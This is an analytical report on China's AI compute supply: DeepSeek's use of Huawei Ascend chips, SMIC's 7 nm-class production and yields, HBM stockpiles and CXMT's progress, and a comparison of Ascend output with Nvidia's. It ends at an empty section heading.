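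Pre-training is harder mainly because it involves far more work. If the 10,000 examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, a generous guess, they would total 100 million tokens. V4-Pro's pre-training used 330,000 times as many. The extra training on operations research texts would raise the 100 million figure, but it was still specialist training on top of a model that already worked.

A longer run on more chips also has many more chances to fail. A week on 128 chips, for example, is about 900 chip-days, while 43 days on 10,000 chips is 430,000. At the same failure rate per chip, the larger run would hit nearly 500 times as many faults. Pre-training also starts from random parameters, and small numerical errors have weeks to build up. The Shenzhen team instead started from parameters that DeepSeek had already trained through its own loss spikes.

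Much of post-training is easier still. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham explain that reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating answers, which is inference, and that separate copies of the model can do this without constantly exchanging data. An Ascend cluster could therefore contribute a lot to a model like V4 without doing the hardest part of its training. The Shenzhen run was more demanding because it updated every parameter, so it is good evidence that V4's training calculations can run efficiently on 910Cs, but it provides little evidence about whether they could keep going for months on thousands of chips.

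### Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks

The most detailed account of DeepSeek's own computing power comes from a leaked transcript that nobody has officially confirmed. *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (Trivium China, 2026) reports that the transcript began circulating online on July 23, 2026, and covers a four-hour meeting Liang held with investors in May. The Low Down (2026), a newsletter that translated parts of it, warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording.

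Some indirect evidence supports the transcript. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that within days DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending its second funding round. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says Liang was reportedly furious about the leak. That reaction makes more sense if the transcript is largely genuine, but it doesn't show that every number in the transcript is accurate.

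In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek has the computing power of about 20,000 H100s. According to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*, he says training a model as large as the biggest current ones would take around 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per GB300, 50,000 GB300s would have more than six times DeepSeek's computing power. He also estimates that China is about two years behind technologically and that Huawei's systems could cost 50% to 200% more than Nvidia's.

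According to Trivium China's summary, Liang thinks a shortage of compute is the one thing holding back China's best labs. But in the part translated by The Low Down, he attributes the gap in post-training mainly to a lack of high-quality labeled data. He says more money or chips would not speed that work up much, because American labs started earlier.

Liang's exchange rate of four Ascends to one Nvidia chip is reasonable for inference but too favorable to Huawei for training. A GB300 does about five times as much raw arithmetic as an Ascend 950DT, but its memory is only about twice as fast, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that it does about three times as much inference. For training, where communication and failures also matter, they put the GB300's advantage at eight or ten to one. At that ratio, replacing 50,000 GB300s would take 400,000 to 500,000 Ascends, at least twice as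 many as Liang said. The estimate comes from a model, not a measured run on 950DTs, and the ratio could narrow as Huawei's software improves.

Liang also said Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than the large internet companies received. Epoch AI rates that chip at roughly half an H100, so the allocation is equivalent to about 8,000 H100s. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that a fleet of this size, mostly running V4-Flash, could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day. They estimate DeepSeek's paid demand at 3 to 10 trillion, so the Ascends could serve its customers with capacity left for post-training.

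According to ChinaTalk, investors asked Liang about training on Huawei chips more than anything else, and he was cautiously optimistic but gave few specifics. He said DeepSeek was buying from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware ecosystem, and that its competitors needed the chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the transcript is accurate, this is the closest DeepSeek has come to admitting that it uses banned hardware. In it, he doesn't say which chips they were or whether any of them were used to train V4.

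## SMIC's 7 nm lines: how Ascend dies are made and how many

The Ascend 950s that Huawei allocated to DeepSeek depend on SMIC far more than the 910Cs do, which Huawei could build largely from its stock of TSMC dies. SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines. It can still print features fine enough for a 7 nm-class chip, but production is slow and many of the dies don't work.

### Printing fine lines without EUV

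Chipmakers build a die in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines then etch the pattern into the material below or deposit new material. The closest line spacing that one exposure can print depends on the light's wavelength:

smallest pitch ≈ 2 × k × wavelength / numerical aperture

Pitch is the distance from one line to the next, and numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor k describes how far engineers can push the process, and it can't go below 0.25. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometer light and have an aperture of 1.35, so with a practical k of 0.28, the smallest pitch they can print is about 80 nanometers.

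Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometer light and can print much finer lines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. SMIC ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government, under U.S. pressure, never let ASML ship it.

The "7 nm" in a process's name doesn't refer to any particular measurement. The most closely spaced wires in SMIC's newest process, N+3, have a pitch of 32.5 nanometers, less than half the smallest pitch a DUV machine can print in one exposure. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) worked out how SMIC makes wires this close together. They cut through a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, and compared it with a chip made on TSMC's N6 process.

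SMIC first prints widely spaced lines and coats their sides with a thin film. It then removes the lines and keeps the film, which leaves two thin walls for every line. This process, called double patterning, halves the pitch, the distance from one line to the next. Quadruple patterning repeats the coating and removal to halve the pitch again. For the fins, the ridges of silicon that carry current through the transistors, SMIC apparently starts with a pitch of 128 nanometers and ends at 32.

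| Layer | SMIC N+3 pitch (nm) | TSMC N6 pitch (nm) | SMIC's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | about 32 | 34 | Quadruple patterning |
| First wiring layer | 32.5 | about 40 | Quadruple patterning |
| Second wiring layer | 38 | 57 | Double patterning |
| Third wiring layer | 40 | about 40 | Double patterning |

TSMC spaces the wires in its first wiring layer more widely, so double patterning is enough there. TSMC can also use EUV for some of N6's layers. SMIC needs more masks and more processing steps, each of which can introduce a defect. The successive patterns also have to line up almost perfectly, or wires will miss the parts they should connect.

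### How long an Ascend takes to make

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about six months to process an Ascend wafer, and that packaging and module assembly take another two, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. TSMC takes 90 to 100 days to process a 7 nm-class wafer and another 30 to 60 days to package the chips, for a total of about four or five months compared with SMIC's eight.

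3DTested attributes the difference mainly to multiple patterning, but that can't fully explain it, because TSMC's first 7 nm process also relied on DUV machines and took much less time. SMIC may have too few of the better machines, or its factories may be slower and less automated.

With an eight-month cycle, the Ascends Huawei finishes in 2026 come from wafers SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026, so a production line that opened in the summer of 2026 would add almost nothing to that year's output. Long cycles also slow yield improvements, since engineers may wait months to see whether a change worked.

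### Equipment controls, stockpiles and Chinese tools

The October 2022 rule restricted American equipment for Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers and below. The Netherlands introduced controls on DUV lithography machines in mid-2023, but SMIC had already stocked up, according to a CSIS report excerpted by a user on the SemiWiki forum. Replacing American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement was therefore a bigger obstacle to expanding 7 nm production than lithography was. The shortage of inspection and measurement tools also held back yields, because engineers need them to trace defects.

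Patel and colleagues describe how Chinese companies use the gaps between countries' rules. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch suppliers from new equipment controls and expects their governments to introduce matching ones. Those governments often act six months later or not at all, so Chinese companies can rush to order years' worth of tools. Restricted tools can also reach China through third countries.

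Even without a loophole, ASML could still sell its NXT:1980 scanners, which can make 7 nm-class chips, to China and even to certain SMIC factories, Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025. 3DTested says a version of this scanner is restricted for SMIC. Both could be correct if the restrictions cover only SMIC's advanced factories, but SMIC could then be tempted to move scanners between sites.

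In early 2026 SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that the company had bought some key tools before it could get the supporting ones, so they "may not be able to form production lines this year". Zhao didn't say what kind of chips the idle tools were for, but Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* presumes that some were for advanced chips. Zhao still expected SMIC's total monthly capacity to grow by about 40,000 wafers during 2026, probably largely for older processes.

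By August, SMIC was using 93.7% of its overall capacity and considering adding equipment to its existing factories, according to TrendForce's *China’s Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026). This was partly to meet demand for the simpler chips that support AI processors, so it doesn't necessarily mean more Ascend production.

Chinese toolmakers are replacing some foreign equipment. Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein Research, told Nikkei Asia in February 2026 that they had made meaningful progress except in lithography. JHICC, a former memory maker on the US blacklist, now lets Chinese companies test their machines and materials on a working production line. Huawei created its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, which copies foreign designs and has raised $2.8 billion.

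Epoch AI thinks China's efforts to build advanced lithography machines probably won't succeed until after 2030. Until then, SMIC can use Chinese tools for more of its other manufacturing steps, but its 7 nm-class lines will probably still depend on foreign scanners. It will also need foreign spare parts and servicing to keep those scanners running.

US controls also cover chip design software, but Huawei has designed several generations of phone chips for SMIC's processes while cut off from the main American programs.

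### N+2, N+3 and the "5 nm" label

SMIC's first 7 nm-class process, N+1, was in use by 2022. Its successor, N+2, let Huawei return to making its own flagship phone processors in 2023, and SMIC also used N+2 for its share of the 910B and 910C dies. The Kirin 9030, which appeared in late 2025, uses the third generation, N+3. Nikkei Asia and Epoch AI say Huawei's latest Ascends use it too.

Sources describe N+3 differently. Nikkei Asia calls it an enhanced 7 nm process meant to reach 5 nm performance. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) places it in the 7 nm class and finds it much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner call it third-generation 7 nm and measured 113 million transistors per square millimeter, compared with 108 million for TSMC's N6 and roughly 138 million for its 5 nm process. N+3 is clearly a 7 nm-class process by density, although a good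 one.

The measurements on which N+3 does better don't change this. Its first wiring layer has a pitch of 32.5 nanometers, finer than the 36 nanometers of the same layer in the chips Intel currently makes with its much newer 18A process. But this layer only carries short connections inside small groups of transistors, and Intel has less need for a fine pitch there because it moved the power wiring to the back of the chip.

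N+3 is still an improvement on N+2. The spacing between transistor gates and the height of the standard building blocks both fell by 9.5%, so the same circuit needs about 18% less area. In a passage quoted by 3DTested, a TechInsights analyst wrote that the firm expects the process to have significant yield problems because its wires are so close together.

Increasing density further without EUV will be harder for SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner think a future N+4 process could match TSMC's 5 nm density, but SMIC would have to use quadruple patterning for at least one more wiring layer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 for the Ascend 970 in late 2028. TSMC's process for Nvidia's current Rubin chips already has twice the density of N+3.

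### Why Huawei shrank the die

A single defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often than small ones. If defects are scattered at random, the yield is:

Y = e^(−A × D)

A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI uses the Kirin 9020, an N+2 phone chip of 137 square millimeters, as an example and assumes that 70% of these dies work. This gives:

D = −ln(0.70) / 137 ≈ 0.0026 defects per mm², or 0.26 per cm²

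At the same defect rate, the yields of the two Ascend dies would be:

910C, 665 mm²: e^(−665 × 0.0026) ≈ 18%

950, 400 mm²: e^(−400 × 0.0026) ≈ 35%

The number of dies that fit on a standard 300-millimeter wafer is approximately:

dies per wafer ≈ (π × 150²) / A − (π × 300) / √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The table combines this die count with the yields. Both Ascend chips need two dies each. The last row uses Epoch AI's ratings of roughly half an H100 for the 950 and 0.77 of an H100 for the 910C.

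| | Kirin 9020 | Ascend 950 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die area (mm²) | 137 | 400 | 665 |
| Dies per wafer | 459 | 143 | 80 |
| Yield | 70% | 35% | 18% |
| Good dies per wafer | about 320 | about 50 | about 14 |
| Chips per wafer, before packaging losses | about 320 | about 25 | about 7 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | – | about 12.5 | about 5.5 |

Each wafer produces about three and a half times as many good dies for the 950 as for the 910C. Half of that improvement comes from fitting more dies on the wafer and half from the better yield. The 950 does arithmetic more slowly than the 910C, but SMIC gets more than twice as much computing power out of each wafer, so the change makes sense for a company with a limited supply of wafers.

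The denser N+3 process explains only part of why the 950's dies are smaller than the 910C's. Shrinking the 910C's two dies by 18% would reduce their combined area from 1,330 to about 1,090 square millimeters, but the 950's dies total 800. Huawei must have removed circuits, moved some to other dies in the package or designed them more compactly. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes advanced packaging as a way for Huawei to make up for the limits of SMIC's processes.

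The calculation assumes that N+3 has the same defect rate as N+2, which may be too favorable to the 950. But N+3 would produce fewer good 950 dies than N+2 produces 910C dies only if it had more than twice as many defects per square centimeter as N+2.

Real yields could also be higher than the formula predicts, because defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without any. A common formula that allows for moderate clustering gives 26% for the 910C die and 41% for the 950 die, starting from the same 70% yield for the phone chip. Huawei can probably also sell some imperfect dies with the faulty cores switched off, which would help explain why it offers the 910B at several speeds.

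### What the reported yields imply

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and reported figures for its AI chips vary widely. In February 2025 the Financial Times put the yield at 40%, enough to make production profitable. Weeks later CSIS put SMIC's yield on advanced chips at about 20%, citing unnamed industry sources, as Fortune (2025) reported. Morgan Stanley expected 30% by the end of 2025 and 70% by 2027, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, which relied on an excerpt of the bank's report posted on social media.

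The table applies each figure to the 665-square-millimeter die and uses the simple formula to work out what it would imply for the 950.

| Estimate | Yield of 665 mm² die | Good dies per wafer | Defects per cm² | Implied yield of 400 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, early 2025 | 20% | 16 | 0.24 | 38% |
| Morgan Stanley, end of 2025 | 30% | 24 | 0.18 | 48% |
| Financial Times, early 2025 | 40% | 32 | 0.14 | 58% |
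| Morgan Stanley, 2027 | 70% | 56 | 0.05 | 81% |

CSIS's figure is close to the 18% in the worked example, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Epoch AI's 70% for the phone chip was only an assumption. The forecast for 2027 looks optimistic because SMIC would have to use worse equipment to match TSMC, whose wafers for Huawei seem to have produced about 58 good dies each.

Low yields make each die more expensive, but Huawei can afford them. SMIC charges much more than TSMC did, according to an unofficial report relayed by Tom's Hardware, though no reliable price is public. If SMIC charged $20,000 per wafer, twice the usual price for TSMC's 7 nm process, 14 good dies would cost about $1,400 each, and the two in a 910C would cost less than $3,000.

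Zafar cites Morgan Stanley's figure of 110,000 yuan (about $15,000) for a 910C as Huawei's cost. It is more likely the selling price, because the same source's figure of 50,000 yuan for a 910B would otherwise imply that Huawei spends more than $150,000 on the chips from each wafer. Either way, the silicon is a modest part of the total, so a bad yield matters mainly because it uses up scarce wafers.

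### How many wafers SMIC can start

SMIC doesn't describe any of its factories as advanced, Nikkei Asia notes, so there is no official figure for its 7 nm capacity. Outside estimates differ by more than a factor of two, partly because they don't all count the same thing.

In June 2025 the investment bank Jefferies expected SMIC to reach nearly 50,000 advanced wafers per month that year, according to The National (2025). Counting only processes at 7 nm and below, Patel and colleagues estimated 45,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The Financial Times reported that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, according to TrendForce (2025).

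Nikkei Asia reported a much lower figure in February 2026. Two people told it that China was producing fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. Tom's Hardware takes these to be monthly figures. One of the two people also mentioned a goal of adding 500,000 by 2030, which seems out of reach without many more lithography machines.

The investment bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 wafers per month for 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 or more for 2026. These numbers fall between the others but are hard to use. Tom's Hardware says they cover processes as old as 28 nanometers, and UBS's wording doesn't make clear whether they are total capacity or additions to it.

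A factory's output can also be lower than its capacity. It may have enough machines in most areas for 45,000 wafers but complete only 20,000 because it lacks inspection tools. Zhao's comment about idle equipment fits this explanation.

SMIC's revenue provides a rough check on these wafer figures. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $10,000 per wafer, 45,000 advanced wafers a month would bring in $1.35 billion a quarter, or 42% of SMIC's revenue, while 20,000 would bring in 19%. If SMIC charges more than TSMC, both shares would be higher.

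The lower figure seems more plausible for a company that still makes mostly older chips. Zhao credited the quarter's unexpectedly strong growth to AI-related demand for power, memory and controller chips, which generally use older processes. But without knowing SMIC's prices, we can't rule out the higher estimate.

### From wafers to Ascend dies

At 14 good dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would yield 280,000 Ascend dies a month, or 3.4 million a year. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers per month to produce "millions of Ascend die per month". That monthly figure is too high, because 20,000 wafers with 80 dies each would contain only 1.6 million dies even if every one worked. They probably meant "per year", since the same article says that SMIC's entire advanced capacity could make tens of millions of dies annually.

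The table shows how many good dies SMIC could make in a year if it used all the wafers for one type of Ascend.

| Wafer starts per month | 910C dies per year (14 per wafer) | 950 dies per year (50 per wafer) |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 1.2 million | 4.2 million |
| 20,000 | 3.4 million | 12 million |
| 45,000 | 7.6 million | 27 million |
| 60,000 | 10.1 million | 36 million |
| 80,000 | 13.4 million | 48 million |

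CSIS's industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. The 3.4 million 910C dies from 20,000 wafers per month would therefore make about 1.3 million working chips a year, if Huawei had enough memory for them.

Another SemiAnalysis forecast also looks too high. According to 3DTested, the firm expected Huawei to receive more than 5 million 910B dies in the fourth quarter of 2026 if SMIC gave it half of its advanced capacity, even with a yield below 50%. Half of 60,000 wafers a month is 90,000 wafers a quarter. At a 50% yield, those wafers would provide 3.6 million dies.

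SMIC has used only part of its advanced capacity for Ascends, and analysts disagree about how much. For 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies. Morgan Stanley's figures of 7,000 AI wafers per month and a 30% yield work out to about 2 million dies a year. JP Morgan forecast that Huawei would get only 600,000 to 650,000 large dies from Chinese factories in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026.

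At CSIS's yield of 20%, SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2025 would require about 13,000 wafers per month and JP Morgan's about 3,300. SMIC could have made enough wafers for either forecast, even by Nikkei Asia's estimate of its output. Huawei's shipments don't show which forecast was closer, because Huawei had enough TSMC dies in stock to supply those shipments without SMIC.

### Phones, Cambricon and other customers

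Huawei's phones compete with its AI chips for the same wafers. One wafer can provide around 320 phone processors or 14 dies for the 910C, enough for seven of those chips. If Huawei makes 30 million phone processors a year (Epoch AI says only that Huawei's phones ship in the tens of millions), it would need about 7,800 wafers a month for them. The same wafers could provide about 4.7 million Ascend 950 dies a year.

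Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SMIC used a relatively small share of its capacity for Ascend chips because phone chips made better business sense. They argued that this could change quickly, since other Chinese phone companies, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, can still order processors from TSMC. Huawei could therefore cut its own phone production without leaving China short of phones. Huawei had once prioritized the 910B over a Kirin phone chip, according to a Reuters report described by Tom's Hardware.

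Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs AI chips, is probably Huawei's largest rival for SMIC's wafers. It planned to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its 590 and 690 models, according to Bloomberg figures in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. JP Morgan expected SMIC to make only 300,000 to 350,000 large dies for Cambricon that year. Making that many would take about 2,000 wafers per month at the defect rate in the worked example. Cambricon would need more wafers to meet its target, unless many of its chips use smaller dies.

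Demand goes well beyond these two companies. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the shortage of manufacturing capacity as a more immediate problem than chip design. Many Chinese chip designers that used to rely on TSMC or Samsung have had to move their orders to SMIC.

People familiar with the arrangements told Nikkei Asia that central and local authorities determine how much wafer capacity each chip designer receives. Huawei has the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip company T-Head, the server maker Sugon and smaller designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX. Huawei can therefore probably get more wafers for Ascends if Beijing considers them a priority, but that would leave fewer for its competitors.

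### Huawei's own factories and Hua Hong

Huawei is also trying to reduce its dependence on SMIC. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It had bought almost none two years earlier. Some of the tools are for production and some are for SiCarrier to take apart and copy.

The Financial Times reported that Huawei was leading the development of three sites in Guanlan, near its headquarters in Shenzhen. Huawei's own factory would make 7 nm phone and Ascend chips, while SiCarrier and the memory startup SwaySure would run the other two sites. TrendForce noted that the plan relied heavily on untested Chinese equipment.

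In August 2025 the newspaper reported that a factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would begin production by the end of the year and that two more would follow in 2026. Together the three could eventually make more chips than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. But in February 2026, Nikkei Asia still described Huawei-linked factories in southern China as preparing for production. One of them, PengXinWei, had become a base for research and pilot lines. Another, Dongguan Guangmao, was founded only in late 2023 and aimed to make chips below 10 nanometers.

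A pilot line needs much more work before it can make thousands of good wafers a month. Huawei's engineers have to get unfamiliar tools to work together on dozens of layers, and even SMIC still has yield problems after years of practice. There is little public evidence that Huawei's own factories were making Ascend dies in large numbers by late 2026.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, may add capacity sooner. SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong on the government's orders, according to Ahmad and Wagner, and Huawei has provided technical help. Hua Hong could therefore start with working recipes instead of developing its own. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* cites a Reuters report that Hua Hong could already make 7 nm-class chips and planned to reach several thousand wafers per month by the end of 2026. If it used 3,000 wafers per month for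 Ascend 950s and matched SMIC's assumed yield, it could make about 1.8 million dies a year, though the first would not be ready until well into 2027.

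## Memory or SMIC: what limits Ascend output in 2026

Each Ascend chip needs memory as well as silicon from a foundry, and estimates of Huawei's yearly output depend largely on how much memory analysts think the company can get. Estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

### Why the output estimates differ

Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave the lowest figure in June 2025. He told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Swarajya and Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Three months later, Patel and colleagues put the year's shipments at 805,000 and called the 200,000 figure significantly off the mark. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026.

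Other figures are for dies rather than finished chips. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a September 2025 Bloomberg article carried by Gulf News, reports that Huawei planned for up to 1 million dies in 2025 and 1.6 million in 2026. The 2026 plan was for 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four, so the 1.6 million dies would make only 700,000 chips.

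The table converts all the estimates to dies, ignoring packaging losses. It treats Kessler's chips as 910Cs.

| Estimate | Year | What it counts | Published figure | Dies in those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | Production capacity | At most 200,000 chips | At most 400,000 |
| Bloomberg | 2025 | Dies, including inventory | Up to 1 million dies | Up to 1 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | Chips shipped | 805,000 chips | 1.5 million |
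| Epoch AI | 2025 | Chips produced | 800,000 chips | About 1.4 million |
| Bloomberg | 2026 | Dies, including inventory | Up to 1.6 million dies | Up to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Chips produced | 1.5 million chips | 3 million |

Kessler may have counted only what Chinese factories could make, leaving out Huawei's stock of TSMC dies. After packaging losses, JP Morgan's forecast for Chinese-made dies that year would be enough for only 225,000 to 245,000 910Cs, not far above his figure. He also spoke before Huawei's output improved that summer, as Gulf News reports.

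The sources also disagree about the number of finished chips. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei would have about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, including 100,000 for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects. Patel and colleagues counted 653,000. Huawei has since said customers have deployed more than 1,000 910C supernodes, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At 384 chips each, that is at least 384,000 910Cs by September 2026. This total doesn't settle the disagreement, because it covers more than one year and leaves out 910Cs in smaller systems.

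In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. McGuire probably confused two of the firm's figures. SemiAnalysis published a figure of 805,000 for 2025, and said Chinese-made memory could support 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026.

The highest forecast came from the US government. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a press report that officials approved H200 sales partly because they thought Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. The committee's chairman doubted that China could make the chip at scale. Three million 910Cs would need 24 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), nearly twice as many as China had stockpiled.

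### How HBM works and how much China stockpiled

Each HBM stack consists of dies of DRAM, the memory that computers use for the data they are working on. The manufacturer etches vertical holes through the silicon and fills them with copper to carry signals between layers. It grinds the wafers down to a few tens of microns, cuts them into dies and joins the dies with tiny solder bumps, typically eight or twelve to a stack. A packaging company then connects the stacks to the logic dies through an interposer, a piece of silicon with thousands of fine wires.

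One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer has a probability p of working and n is the number of layers, the yield is:

stack yield = p^n

For 70% of eight-layer memory stacks to work, each layer must succeed 95.6% of the time. If that rate drops to 86%, only 30% of the stacks work, so a company that is fairly good at each step can still lose most of its stacks.

The United States announced its controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues say the controls covered anything more advanced than HBM2E, a generation from around 2020. The controls must have covered HBM2E too, or Chinese companies would have had little reason to rush to buy it. Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks in all, and other sources brought China's total to 13 million.

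Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million. It estimates that Huawei put 6.1 million of these into 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. If 80% of the packages worked, this would have used up 7.6 million stacks and left 2.8 million, enough for another 280,000 working 910Cs. Epoch AI expects the remaining stacks to run out in 2026.

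Smuggling adds to the HBM supply, but the amount is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates it from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, assuming the excess came from smuggled HBM at $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

### How far CXMT has got

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is the main hope for replacing foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues estimated its total capacity at about 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025, but very little of that was for HBM. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. US rules restrict some of the newest equipment for bonding HBM layers, but Patel and colleagues thought CXMT could use older machines more slowly without much extra cost. Japanese suppliers could still sell it tools for making the stacks' vertical connections.

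SemiAnalysis has since estimated that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a wafer and finishing the Ascend chip that uses it, so much of the increase planned for 2026 will come too late for that year's chips.

By August 2026 CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a generation close to the leading edge, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report from October 28 that CXMT planned to start limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 than SK Hynix's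 HBM3E.

Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November. Huawei says it designed the memory for its Ascend 950 itself, but it has not named the manufacturer, which could be CXMT or a smaller Chinese company, or a foreign supplier.

### The Ascend 950: one die, two kinds of memory

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same compute dies. Epoch AI puts the 8-bit speed of each version at 1 petaFLOP/s, about half that of an H100. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. The 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes and 2.5 times the bandwidth, 4 terabytes per second.

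The PR is intended mainly for prefill, when a model reads a prompt. Arithmetic speed matters most at this stage. The DT's faster memory is more useful for decode, when the model writes its answer. Huawei can therefore save its HBM for the DT.

TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) reports Huawei's claim that the 950 uses self-developed HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper, slower memory found in phones. A purported photograph of the chip shows memory modules too far from the compute dies for HBM, and the memory's low speed also fits LPDDR. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large quantities.

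The DT also comes in a 96-gigabyte version with the same memory speed. That version probably has four stacks with eight layers each instead of twelve, which would be easier for CXMT to make.

Epoch AI estimates Ascend output in 2026 by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. The last column uses its ratings of about 0.5 of an H100 for the 950 and 0.77 for the 910C.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
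|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Probably LPDDR from CXMT | 379,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 121,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100-equivalents, so rounding the ratings makes little difference. More than 40% of this computing power depends on foreign memory, and only about 14% comes from chips with Chinese HBM. The 950PR makes up half of the chips but provides less than a third of their combined memory bandwidth.

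The estimate of 240,000 DTs with Chinese HBM now looks optimistic. They need nearly a million good stacks, and in late October CXMT was only preparing for limited HBM3E production. Each stack in a DT also has to deliver 1 terabyte per second, while standard HBM3 delivers about 0.8. Without those DTs, Huawei's output would fall to about 1.26 million chips, equivalent to about 760,000 H100s, unless it has found another source of HBM.

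### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would produce a quarter as many chips but provide less than 4% as much computing power, because Nvidia's chips are nearly seven times as fast on average. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, that figure reaches only 6%.

This result doesn't depend much on which production estimate is right. McGuire calculated that Huawei's output in 2026 would be about 4% of Nvidia's if it made 2 million chips, and less than 3% if it made 1 million. For 2025 he deliberately assumed a high figure of 800,000 chips, which he described as twice the highest public estimate. Patel and colleagues had already published almost the same number as their ordinary estimate, but even that many chips would have given Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's output.

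With Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei's 2026 output would be 121,000 H100-equivalents in arithmetic speed, or about 0.5% of Nvidia's. In memory speed, which matters more when a model generates answers, the share would be 1.4%. The practical gap is probably wider than either figure implies, because Nvidia's software is better.

### Is memory really the tighter limit?

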